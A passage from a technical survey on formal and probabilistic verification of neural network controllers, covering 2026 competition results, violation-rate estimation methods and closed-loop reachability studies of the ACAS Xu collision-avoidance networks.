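Two of the competition tools, NNV and nnenum, store each polytope as a star set, which consists of a centre point, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far one may move along them. A weighted sum changes the centre and the directions but not the limits, so this step takes little computation. At an unstable unit, the tool cuts the star in two where the value entering the unit is zero. In the part where the unit is off, it sets that coordinate to zero. After the last layer, the tool uses linear programming to determine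 whether any star overlaps the unsafe output region.

For the two-action controller, the tool cuts the region once, at d = 0.25, and obtains two line segments:

| Distance d | First end (go, turn) | Second end (go, turn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | (0, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.65) |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | (0.5, 0.65) | (0.5, 0.4) |

Neither segment goes beyond a go score of 0.5, so property A holds. The second segment reaches (0.5, 0.5), where go ties with turn, and continues into the region where go wins, so property B is violated. One calculation is enough to check both properties, whereas a satisfiability search would start again for the second. Because each star stays linked to the inputs, the tool can also trace an unsafe output back to one counterexample or to all of them.

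The drawback is that the number of stars can double at every unstable unit, so NNV leaves the exact calculation until last. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first searches for a counterexample among a fixed number of sample inputs. If it finds none, it tries increasingly precise over-approximations, and it computes the exact set only if they fail.

In exact arithmetic all four methods are sound. They differ in what leads to each verdict:

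| Method | Holds | Violated | Undecided | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability search | Every branch ends in a contradiction | An assignment meets all constraints | Time or memory runs out | Yes |
| Interval bounds | The output box is outside Y | The output box is entirely in Y | The output box is partly in Y | No |
| Linear bounds with branch and bound | The bounds rule out Y on every part | A tested input gives an output in Y | Time or memory runs out | Yes, with splits on units |
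| Exact reachable sets | No polytope overlaps Y | A polytope overlaps Y | Time or memory runs out | Yes |

### What the 2026 tools could decide

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, not including Marabou. α,β-CROWN came first. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. Three tools decided all of them, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 are violated. The table shows how many instances each of seven tools decided correctly on this benchmark and on two others that involve control. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which are shapes that track how values depend on one another, as linear bounds do.

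| Tool | Main method | ACAS Xu (186) | cersyve (12) | LSNC-ReLU (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 186 | 12 | 80 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture, including linear bounds and star sets | 186 | 12 | 80 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 186 | 11 | 8 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 184 | 11 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Satisfiability search with bounds | 183 | 12 | 0 |
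| nnenum | Star sets | 183 | 3 | 0 |
| NNV | Sampling, then star sets | 177 | 5 | 9 |

The organisers also penalised nnenum for one answer on ACAS Xu and one on cersyve.

The leading tools needed a few seconds or less for most ACAS Xu instances. On one of the hardest, α,β-CROWN needed 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1, Vibecheck 18.1, NeuralSAT 43 and nnenum 67. Violations were usually quicker to find than proofs, and α,β-CROWN typically found one in about a third of a second. NNV found all 47 violations in seven to eight seconds each. These uniform times suggest that NNV's initial sampling was enough to find them, and that none is confined to a very small part of its input region.

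In 2017, Reluplex decided 166 of the 171 queries that Katz and colleagues gave it. The runs that finished took about ten days of computing time in total. PyRAT's published times for the 2026 benchmark add up to roughly five minutes, not counting a start-up time of 7.5 seconds per run. The competition results don't state which property each instance belongs to, but their order and verdicts match the original numbering. On that reading, individual properties compare as follows:

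| ACAS Xu property | Reluplex, 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bound on the clear-of-conflict score) | 2 hours 40 minutes per network on average, with 4 timeouts | PyRAT: under 3 seconds per network |
| 6 (clear of conflict when the other aircraft is far away and not ahead) | 50 hours | Vibecheck: 8.4 seconds |
| 7 (no strong turns) | Timeout | α,β-CROWN: violated, 0.4 seconds |

Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain. Reluplex was a proof-of-concept program, whereas most of the 2026 tools ran on machines with a graphics processor. But nnenum decided 183 instances within the time limit using 64 ordinary processors and no graphics processor. Familiarity may also have helped, since ACAS Xu has been a standard test for years, and the organisers aim to reduce the tuning of tools in future competitions.

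Some simpler entries give a rough idea of what bounds and splitting each contribute. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool, uses linear bounds without splitting and proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. Agate, an unfinished tool that combines interval bounds with splitting of the input region, proved 85. α,β-CROWN uses both linear bounds and splitting and proved all 139. SobolBox samples and optimises inputs and answers "holds" if the outputs it finds stay clear of the unsafe region. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, so its answers of "holds" are not proofs. It scored 157 on ACAS Xu without a mistake but received two penalties on an image-generation benchmark.

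The cersyve benchmark consists of control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines a controller, a model of how the system moves, and a certificate, which is a function meant to guarantee that the system stays safe. The input region is the entire bounded state space. Half of the 12 certificates fail. α,β-CROWN decided every instance in under three seconds. NeuralSAT also decided them all, but took 87 seconds on one proof.

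LSNC-ReLU separated the tools much more sharply. It concerns a controller for a small drone that moves in a vertical plane, together with a Lyapunov function V, a measure of distance from the target state that has to shrink at every step. A verifier must show that V(x) exceeds its value one step later throughout a ring-shaped set of states. Bounding the two values separately would be nearly useless, since both vary over almost the same range. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 instances, of which 68 hold and 12 are violated. NNV found nine of the violations and PyRAT eight, but neither proved any property, and no other tool decided any instance correctly. The time limit was short, averaging about 27 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues list the network with only 275 parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, so size doesn't explain the difficulty.

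## The view that a verdict should say how much fails

A single counterexample was enough to establish each of the 47 ACAS Xu violations in the 2026 competition, however much of the input region was unsafe. Marzari and colleagues consider a verdict of "violated" too little information, because two networks may both receive it when one fails only in a small area around the counterexample and the other fails in many large areas.

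*The #DNN-Verification Problem* gives the example of choosing among several trained controllers that all violate a property. They all get the same yes-or-no verdict, but an engineer can rank them by how much fails. The engineer can also watch that amount shrink during retraining, while the verdict stays "violated" until the last counterexample is gone. An engineer who knows where the unsafe inputs lie can also add them to the training data or, as in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, have a runtime guard correct the controller's actions there.

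Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, use the amount of failure during training. When a simulated robot collides, they draw a small box around the state where it happened and sample inputs from that box. They reduce the robot's reward by the share of samples for which the controller would choose the same action again. An ordinary collision penalty carries no information about neighbouring states, so the robot has to collide in many of them to learn to avoid them.

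Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, similarly object to the worst-case rule because formal solvers treat all violations equally. Changing one pixel of an image can fail a whole region, just as a large unsafe area would.

### Violation rate and safe rate

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, introduced two measures of the amount. The violation rate is the share of the input region, by volume, in which the controller violates the property:

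violation rate = volume of {x in X with f(x) in Y} / volume of X.

The safe rate is the share of the region in which the controller satisfies the property, so the safe rate and the violation rate add up to 100%. The two-action controller violates property B from d = 0.4 to 0.5 in a region that runs from 0 to 0.5, so its violation rate is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

Someone has to set a limit to turn a rate into a pass or a fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define a property in *PREMAP* with three parts, (I, O, p). A network satisfies the property if at least a share p of the input region I leads to outputs in the safe set O. In their example, a network assigns vehicles to four parking lots and must choose the first lot for at least 90% of the positions inside it. The two-action controller passes property B with p = 0.75, which allows a violation rate of up to 25%, but fails with p = 0.9, which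 allows up to 10%.

Even a 0% limit on the violation rate is weaker than the worst-case rule, because a single point has no volume. For example, the isolated tie at d = 0.4 in the region from 0 to 0.4 is a violation, but the violation rate is still zero.

Corsi and colleagues average the violation rates when a task has several properties. Averaging can hide a serious failure, since rates of 0% and 40% give the same average as two rates of 20%.

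### Computing the rate by splitting

Corsi and colleagues' method starts with the whole input region and bounds each action's score. If the forbidden action's highest possible score is below another action's lowest, the region is safe. If its lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, the region is unsafe. Otherwise the method cuts the region in two and repeats the test on each piece. At the end it adds up the volumes of the safe and unsafe pieces separately.

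The table shows how this works for property B if the tool judges every piece correctly and always halves the undecided piece.

| Cut at d | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Possible violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 0.375 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% to 25% |
| 0.4375 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% to 25% |
| 0.40625 | 75% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 18.75% to 25% |
| 0.390625 | 78.125% | 18.75% | 3.125% | 18.75% to 21.875% |

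Repeated halving never cuts at exactly 0.4, so a small undecided piece always remains. That piece often doesn't affect whether the controller meets a pass limit. Two cuts are enough to show that the controller passes under the 25% limit, and three are enough to show that it fails under the 10% limit.

With one input, only one piece at a time stays undecided, but with five, the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs can run through a great many boxes, and computing sound bounds for each box takes time. Corsi and colleagues therefore estimate the bounds by running the controller on random inputs from each box and taking the lowest and highest scores. In one comparison, an output's true range was about 0.0091 wide. The formal tool Neurify bounded it with a range 11 wide, while the estimate from 20 samples was 0.0063 wide. A sampled range is never wider than the true range and is usually narrower,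 so the method may label a box safe when it contains some unsafe inputs. For this reason, they call it semi-formal. On three ACAS properties, the method's safe rates were within 1% of Neurify's, and it ran several times faster.

Corsi and colleagues warn that the violation rate is not the probability of a violation in use. The rate weights all inputs equally by volume, but some inputs occur far more often than others. For example, a vehicle that approaches an obstacle from far away enters the region of property B at d = 0.5, so it meets an unsafe input on every approach even though the violation rate is one in five.

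The rate also depends on how the engineer scales the inputs. If the sensor reported the square of the distance, the region would run from 0 to 0.25 and the unsafe part from 0.16 to 0.25. The violation rate would be 36%, although the vehicle would behave the same in every situation. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* recommends the rate as an estimate of the probability of an unsafe action, but that estimate is correct only if inputs are spread evenly over the region.

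### Exact counting and its hardness

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* gets the exact rate by replacing the estimated bounds with a complete verifier, which it queries twice for each piece. The first query checks whether the piece contains an unsafe input, and the second checks whether it contains a safe one. If only one answer is yes, every input in the piece is of that kind. If both answers are yes, the method cuts the piece in half.

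The method treats the inputs as points on a fine grid so that the halving ends. In a small example with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, 8,951 of 10,201 points are unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7%. A coarse grid can shift the rate slightly. With the same spacing, 11 of the 51 distances in property B's region are unsafe, which gives a violation rate of 21.6% instead of 20%.

Exact counting soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. It took between three and four hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and had not finished after 24 hours for networks with five inputs. Those runs used an older verifier. A current one would answer each query faster, but the number of pieces would still grow quickly with the number of inputs.

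Counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists. The proof uses the translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks from the previous section. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so a fast method for counting unsafe inputs would also count 3-SAT solutions quickly, and no fast method for that is known. Finding the whole set of unsafe inputs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P, because the set also gives the count. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites this hardness as the reason for recent work on approximate methods.

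Approximating the count can be hard too. Marzari and colleagues note that no fast deterministic method can guarantee an estimate within a constant factor of the true count unless P equals NP. Such an estimate would be zero only when the true count was zero, so anyone who had it would know whether a counterexample exists. Estimating the failure rate to within one percentage point is much easier, because the estimate doesn't have to distinguish a rate of zero from one in a million. Random sampling is enough, however large the network is.

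### What random samples can establish

The formula for the chance of missing a small fault can also be turned around. If the violation rate is r or more, n independent random inputs are all safe with a probability of at most (1 − r)ⁿ. To bring that probability down to δ, an engineer needs

n = ln δ / ln(1 − r)

samples, rounded up. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, derive this formula from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. For r = 1% and δ = 1%, it gives 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so 459 safe samples support the claim that the violation rate is below 1% with 99% confidence.

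| Claim about the violation rate | Safe samples needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 44 |
| Below 1% | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% | 46,050 |
| Below one in a million | About 4.6 million |
| Exactly zero | No number is enough |

No finite sample can show that the rate is zero, since a small enough fault can escape any number of tests.

The 99% describes the test rather than the controller, whose violation rate either is below 1% or is not. If it is not, the engineer has at most a 1% chance of drawing 459 safe samples.

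If some samples are unsafe, their share of the total estimates the unsafe rate. For 200 unsafe samples out of 1,000, the estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That would be precise enough to judge property B under both limits.

CountingProVe, the approximate method from *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, samples some violating inputs and cuts the region at their median along one input dimension, so that each side contains about half of the violations. It keeps one side at random and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. After s cuts, it multiplies the violating volume in that piece by 2ˢ to estimate the total.

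For property B, the median of the unsafe distances is 0.45. Each side of that cut contains unsafe distances with a total length of 0.05, and doubling this gives the correct rate of 20%. A bad cut, such as one at 0.25, would give 0% or 40% depending on which side the tool kept. The guarantee relies on the average still being 20%. CountingProVe lowers each estimate slightly, repeats the procedure, and reports the smallest result as a lower limit on the violation rate. With the published settings of 350 repetitions and a reduction factor of 2^0.02, the probability that this limit is too high is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Bad cuts make the limit less informative but no less reliable. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper limit.

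For the ACAS Xu property that the "clear of conflict" advisory must never rank worst, CountingProVe took about four hours to place one network's violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. Marzari and colleagues later tested a million random inputs for the same property and network in 0.6 seconds and found about 0.75% of them unsafe, with a statistical margin below 0.02 percentage points. Plain sampling was faster and more precise for estimating the rate, but it doesn't outline the areas where the controller fails.

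### Enclosing the unsafe inputs

Other methods work backwards from the unsafe outputs to the set of inputs that cause them, called the preimage of those outputs. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that computes a set guaranteed to contain the whole preimage. It bounds an input, or a weighted sum of inputs, over all cases in which the output is unsafe. Each bound rules out part of the input region, and the set is what remains.

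For property B, INVPROP would look for the smallest distance at which go can score at least as high as turn. The margin turn − go equals 0.9 − 3d + 2h2, where h2 is the unstable hidden unit. Replacing h2 with its lower bound of zero leaves 0.9 − 3d, which is zero or less only when d is at least 0.3. The unsafe inputs therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and the violation rate is at most 40%. With the tighter bound h2 ≥ d − 0.25, the margin is at least 0.4 − d, which narrows the range to the exact unsafe set, between 0.4 and 0.5.

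Earlier tools propagated bounds forward from the inputs. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output to tighten the bounds on hidden units, and repeats this several times. On a control benchmark with two state variables, the input sets it computed were over 2,500 times tighter than those of previous work. Kotha and colleagues have built the algorithm into α,β-CROWN. The resulting set contains every input that violates the property, so if the set is empty, the property holds. If it isn't, its volume gives an upper limit on the violation rate, but that limit may be far too high. The set is convex, so if the controller fails in two separate areas, the set also covers the safe inputs between them unless the tool splits the region first.

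PREMAP, a framework by Zhang and colleagues, can compute inner and outer approximations of a preimage, the set of inputs that lead to given outputs. The inner approximation contains only such inputs, and the outer one contains all of them. Both consist of non-overlapping polytopes, which the tool refines by splitting on inputs or hidden units. It uses random samples to choose where to split, but the approximations are provably correct. If an inner approximation of the safe inputs fills at least 75% of the region, the controller passes a 25% limit on the violation rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure for checking such limits is sound and complete.

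### Locating areas by sampling

ε-ProVe, the method by Marzari and colleagues, resembles the splitting method of Corsi and colleagues but attaches a confidence level to the result. It tests 3,500 random inputs in each box. If all are safe it labels the box safe, if all are unsafe it labels the box unsafe, and otherwise it splits the box until a minimum size. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of any box labelled safe is unsafe.

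Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much of the safe area ε-ProVe finds. If the safe area consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest piece the tool considers, it finds at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵐ of that area, where m is the number of inputs. With k = 10, that is 64% for two inputs, 33% for five and less than 1% for 22. Actual results were much better than this bound. On two-input networks, ε-ProVe's safe rates were within 2% of the exact ones, and it took less than half a second.

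Missing a little of the safe area can inflate the violation rate. For the ACAS Xu network with a sampled violation rate of about 0.75%, ε-ProVe identified 97.47% of the region as safe. Counting the rest as unsafe would give a violation rate of 2.53%, more than three times the sampled rate. For another network, ε-ProVe labelled the entire region safe, and Marzari and colleagues used a formal verifier to confirm that no counterexample existed, which sampling could not have shown.

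RF-ProVe, by Marzari and colleagues, aims to describe the same areas with fewer boxes. It trains many small decision trees on 20,000 random inputs and the controller's responses to them. Each tree divides the region into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those in which every training input gave the output of interest. A box with few training inputs may look uniform by chance, so the tool draws fresh samples from it and discards it if any gives a different output. The settings allow an error of 0.5% per box at 99.9% confidence, which requires 1,379 samples. Without this resampling, the error on a simulated lunar lander rose from 0.3% to 3.54%.

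PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, makes verifiers that use linear bounds more decisive, rather than mapping unsafe areas. Such verifiers first need a range for each hidden unit, and PT-LiRPA takes narrower ranges from random samples. In a small example where an output's true minimum is −33, the usual method gives a lower bound of −42 and PT-LiRPA gives −34.4. Its basic guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the bounds hold for at least a chosen share of the inputs. If they show no violation, the violation rate is probably below some limit, such as 0.1%. Running the controller on 4,603 random inputs and finding no unsafe output would support the same conclusion at 99% confidence.

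PT-LiRPA also has a stronger guarantee, which covers every input with high probability. To obtain it, the tool widens each range by a margin estimated from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. The estimate assumes that extreme values follow a certain regular pattern. If a unit's value rises sharply in a tiny area that no sample hits, those gaps don't reflect the rise.

| Method | Result | Guarantee |
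|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | The violation rate | Exact on the chosen grid |
| CountingProVe | Lower and upper limits on the rate | Each limit is correct with a chosen confidence |
| INVPROP | A set around the unsafe inputs | Contains all of them, and possibly safe ones |
| PREMAP | Inner and outer sets | The inner set has no wrong inputs, and the outer set misses none |
| ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe | Boxes of one kind of input | With a chosen confidence, each box is almost entirely correct |
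| PT-LiRPA | Bounds on the output | Correct for most inputs with a chosen confidence, or for all under further assumptions |

### Coverage, error and time

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reprints a comparison from the RF-ProVe paper. Each cell in the table below gives the share of the target set that the method found, the share of its answer that was wrong, and the time in seconds. VCAS is an aircraft collision avoidance system, CartPole is the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and Dubins rejoin is an aerospace control task.

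| Task and coverage goal | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, 90% | 100%, 0%, 6,352 | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 | 90.48%, 0.02%, 0.65 | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 |
| CartPole, 75% | Not run | 75.5%, 0%, 32.4 | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 |
| Lunar lander, 75% | Not run | 75.1%, 0%, 85.4 | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12.2 | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 |
| Dubins rejoin, 90% | Not run | 78.7%, 0%, 656 | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 |

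On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times faster than the exact method, but it only had to cover about 90% of the set, while the exact method had to find all of it. PREMAP reached the same target as RF-ProVe in 12.8 seconds without any wrong inputs. The sampling methods have a clearer advantage on Dubins rejoin, the hardest of the four tasks, where only RF-ProVe reached the target. RF-ProVe was slower than ε-ProVe on CartPole and the lunar lander, but its answers are simpler. On Dubins rejoin it returned 136 boxes, against 4,929 for ε-ProVe.

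The survey describes the target sets as unsafe inputs, but in the original experiments they are the inputs for which a particular action scores highest, and nothing marks that action as unsafe. The figures are therefore not violation rates, though this doesn't affect the speed comparison.

If the target set is unsafe, a guard that relied on a map with 90% coverage would miss a tenth of the dangerous inputs. An outer approximation would be better because it would include every dangerous input, though it might make the guard intervene unnecessarily.

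### The worst-case reply

Supporters of the worst-case rule can accept all of these calculations and still reject a pass limit above zero, mainly because a small volume may contain the inputs that matter most. In the head-on encounter that Katz and colleagues defined for ACAS Xu, for example, distances span 300 feet out of a possible 60,760, and the two angles are confined to about 1.9% and 0.7% of a full circle. Together these limits leave less than one millionth of the network's input space, even before the limits on speed. A network that chose the wrong action in every such encounter, and nowhere else, would pass almost any limit because its violation rate over the whole space would be below 0.0001%.

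One answer is to write separate properties for dangerous situations, as Katz and colleagues did. The same network would have a violation rate of 100% if the rate were measured over the head-on region alone.

Another answer is to measure how likely unsafe inputs are instead of how much volume they occupy. The formula for safe samples works for any distribution from which an engineer can draw independent inputs, including recorded flights. If 459 random draws from a large collection of recordings all produce safe outputs, the engineer can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the recorded situations lead to an unsafe output. The result applies to future flights only if they resemble the recorded ones.

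The limit would also have to be far below 1%, because at one decision per second, a 1% rate means 864 unsafe decisions a day. Supporting a limit of one in a billion requires about 4.6 billion safe samples. Marzari and colleagues report a speed of a million samples in 0.6 seconds for ACAS Xu, so this would take about 46 minutes. α,β-CROWN usually takes only a few seconds to prove that an ACAS Xu property has no counterexample.

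The case for reporting rates is much stronger once a verifier has found a violation, and much of this research uses them at that point. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, a verdict of "holds" needs no further investigation, and only a verdict of "violated" raises the question of how much fails. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli likewise present their probabilistic method as a complement to formal verification, for queries that formal tools cannot settle. A lower rate on the same region can help an engineer decide which of two failed controllers to repair, if neither one's failures are concentrated in the more dangerous situations. Approving either controller for use would require a separate argument about how often the remaining unsafe inputs occur and how much harm they could cause.

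## The view that safety must be judged over time

The harm a controller's output does depends on what happens next. An aircraft may have time to recover from a wrong turn, or may collide after a series of turns that each looked reasonable. Some researchers therefore judge safety over many steps of the closed loop, which is the controller together with the system it steers. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer call a check of the network by itself "open-loop" and argue that such checks alone "cannot justify the safety" of the whole system, because they ignore its physics.

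On this view, a constraint on single outputs may be neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because a controller can violate the constraint without ever causing a collision, or satisfy it and still cause one.

### Adding motion to the two-action controller

The two-action controller goes forward when the distance d to the obstacle is at least 0.4 and turns when d is shorter. Suppose each go action shortens d by a step s. A turn avoids the obstacle if d is at least 0.2, and otherwise comes too late. Every run starts with d between 0.4 and 1.

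The controller violates property B, which requires it to turn at every distance up to 0.5, but every run is safe when s = 0.2. The vehicle only goes forward when d is at least 0.4, so no step brings d below 0.2, and the vehicle always has room to turn. Property B therefore isn't necessary for safety.

Now let s = 0.3 and restrict property B to distances from 0 to 0.35, where it holds. A run that starts at 0.45 goes forward to 0.15, where the controller turns too late. The restricted property isn't sufficient for safety either, because the controller never broke it in this run: 0.45 is outside the property's input region, and the controller did turn at 0.15.

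| Step s | Start | What the vehicle does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | Goes to 0.25, turns | Safe |
| 0.2 | 1 | Goes to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, turns | Safe |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Goes to 0.3, turns | Safe |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Goes to 0.15, turns | Collision |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | Goes to 0.45 and 0.15, turns | Collision |

The network is the same in every row.

### Reach and avoid conditions

Judging a controller in closed loop requires a set of start states, a model of how each action changes the state, a set of states to avoid, and usually a set of goal states and a number of steps T. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions. The avoid condition requires that no run enters an avoid state at any step up to T. The reach condition requires that every run enters the goal set by step T, though not necessarily at the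 same step. Without the reach condition, a vehicle that never moved would pass. If the model includes disturbances such as wind, a state can have several possible successors, and both conditions must hold for all of them.

In the example, a state is an avoid state if the vehicle is still heading for the obstacle and d is below 0.2. The goal is to have turned away in time. With s = 0.2, both conditions hold for T = 5 because the longest run is four go actions and a turn.

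A counterexample is now a start state, together with any disturbances, that leads to a failed run. The controller may make its mistake in a later state. With s = 0.3, for example, going forward from 0.75 is harmless in itself, and the decision that causes the failure comes one step later, at 0.45.

### Forward reachable sets

The most common way to check these conditions is to compute the forward reachable sets, which contain every state the system can be in after one step, after two, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the avoid set, the avoid condition holds. Tools usually compute over-approximations, and each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess tends to grow.

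The example with s = 0.2 shows how this causes a false alarm. After one step the distances run from 0.2 to 0.8, so some vehicles will turn next and others will go forward. A tool that stores only this interval and the two possible actions must allow for every combination of distance and action, including going forward from 0.2, which the controller never does. The next set then extends down to d = 0 and overlaps the avoid set. The tool can remove the false alarm by splitting the start region into [0.4, 0.6), [0.6, 0.8), [0.8, 1) and the single point 1, because all distances in a piece then lead to the same action at each step.

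Rotation is another source of excess. The smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If a tool drew a new box after each of ten such turns, the area would grow 1,024-fold, even though the true set would stay the same size.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes two ways of computing the sets. "Concrete" analysis draws a new box at every step and loses information about how the variables depended on one another. "Symbolic" analysis bounds later states by linear functions of the start state, which preserves these dependencies but requires the tool to reason about many steps at once. The simplest way to do this is to copy the network for every step, but Mandal and colleagues warn that this greatly increases the complexity of verification.

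### Backward reachable sets

A tool can also work backward from the avoid states to find the states that lead to them. With s = 0.3, the distance drops below 0.2 in one step when the controller goes forward from a distance of 0.4 up to 0.5. The states two steps from a collision are those from 0.7 up to 0.8, and the only start state three steps away is d = 1. A third of the start region therefore leads to a collision. With s = 0.2, a collision would require the controller to go forward from a distance below 0.4, which it never does, so no start state ever leads to one.

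Disturbances complicate the backward calculation, so Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that may reach a target, depending on the disturbance, from states that must reach it whatever the disturbance. A tool checking the avoid condition has to include every state that may lead to a collision, so it can safely overestimate that set. For the reach condition, it has to include only states that must reach the goal, and leaving some of them out is safe.

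### Closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu

Three studies examined whether the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. Each defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally without enough vertical separation, and each assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, followed encounters from the moment the intruder came within 8,000 feet. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small boxes and split a box further when the proof failed. After about 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the start states. The other 9.7% are undecided, because the proof may have failed only due to over-approximation. When the intruder approached from the front left or front right, they proved safety for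 only around 75% of the start states.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues chose ten encounters in which the aircraft would collide if neither turned. In each, the starting position of the controlled aircraft (the ownship) could vary by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. Two tools, nnenum and NNV, proved all ten safe, including those with an intruder approaching from the side. nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter on average and NNV about 39 hours. In two encounters the tools disagreed about which advisory the networks would issue at some step, and so about the path flown. The researchers attribute this to small differences in how the tools modelled the aircraft's motion.

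Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover the system's whole operating range by working backwards from collisions. They changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. This limits the number of possible inputs, so a tool can run the networks on each one. Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 cases. For each case, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, kept the grid cells in which the networks would have issued the required advisory, and repeated the process. If these steps led back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they formed a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

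Bak and Tran replayed such paths without the rounding and found collisions in the original networks, usually in under a minute of computing. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached from behind and the ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

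| | Clavière and colleagues | Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds | 700 ft/s (ownship) and 600 ft/s (intruder) | Fixed in each encounter | 100 to 1,200 ft/s (ownship) and 0 to 1,200 ft/s (intruder) |
| Altitude | Same | Same | Same, or converging |
| Time between advisories | 1 second | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Result | 90.3% of start states proved safe | All ten encounters proved safe | Collisions found |

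The results are consistent, because the proofs cover much narrower conditions than the search that found collisions. The controllers also differ slightly, since the networks in the ten encounters issue an advisory only once every two seconds.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the version with rounding and checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, close 2,400 feet in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. This gap doesn't cast doubt on the collisions that Bak and Tran found. In the original networks, their search of ownship speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second found a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

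They also tested how well random simulation finds collisions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, the number used to evaluate the original networks, but drew the encounters evenly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch had 17 collisions on average. With converging altitudes, all 100 batches together had only about seven, so at least about 90 batches had none. The simulated collisions mostly involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. At the same altitude, the fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882.

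### Two methods from 2026

FABRIC, the strategy proposed by Akinwande and colleagues, computes forward sets for most of the steps and backward sets for the last few, then compares them where they meet. The avoid condition holds if no forward set overlaps the avoid set and the last forward set contains no state that may lead to a collision in the remaining steps. The reach condition holds if every state in the last forward set is guaranteed to reach the goal.

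In a test with a simplified car, FABRIC computed 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards. With the largest of three controllers, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while FABRIC took 385 seconds for the reach condition and 409 for the avoid condition. One forward run checks both conditions, so FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast overall. With the two smaller controllers, it was just over twice as fast. FABRIC was slower on the other two systems. On a simple cart, forward analysis took only two or three seconds, and on an aircraft attitude controller, FABRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis to check both conditions.

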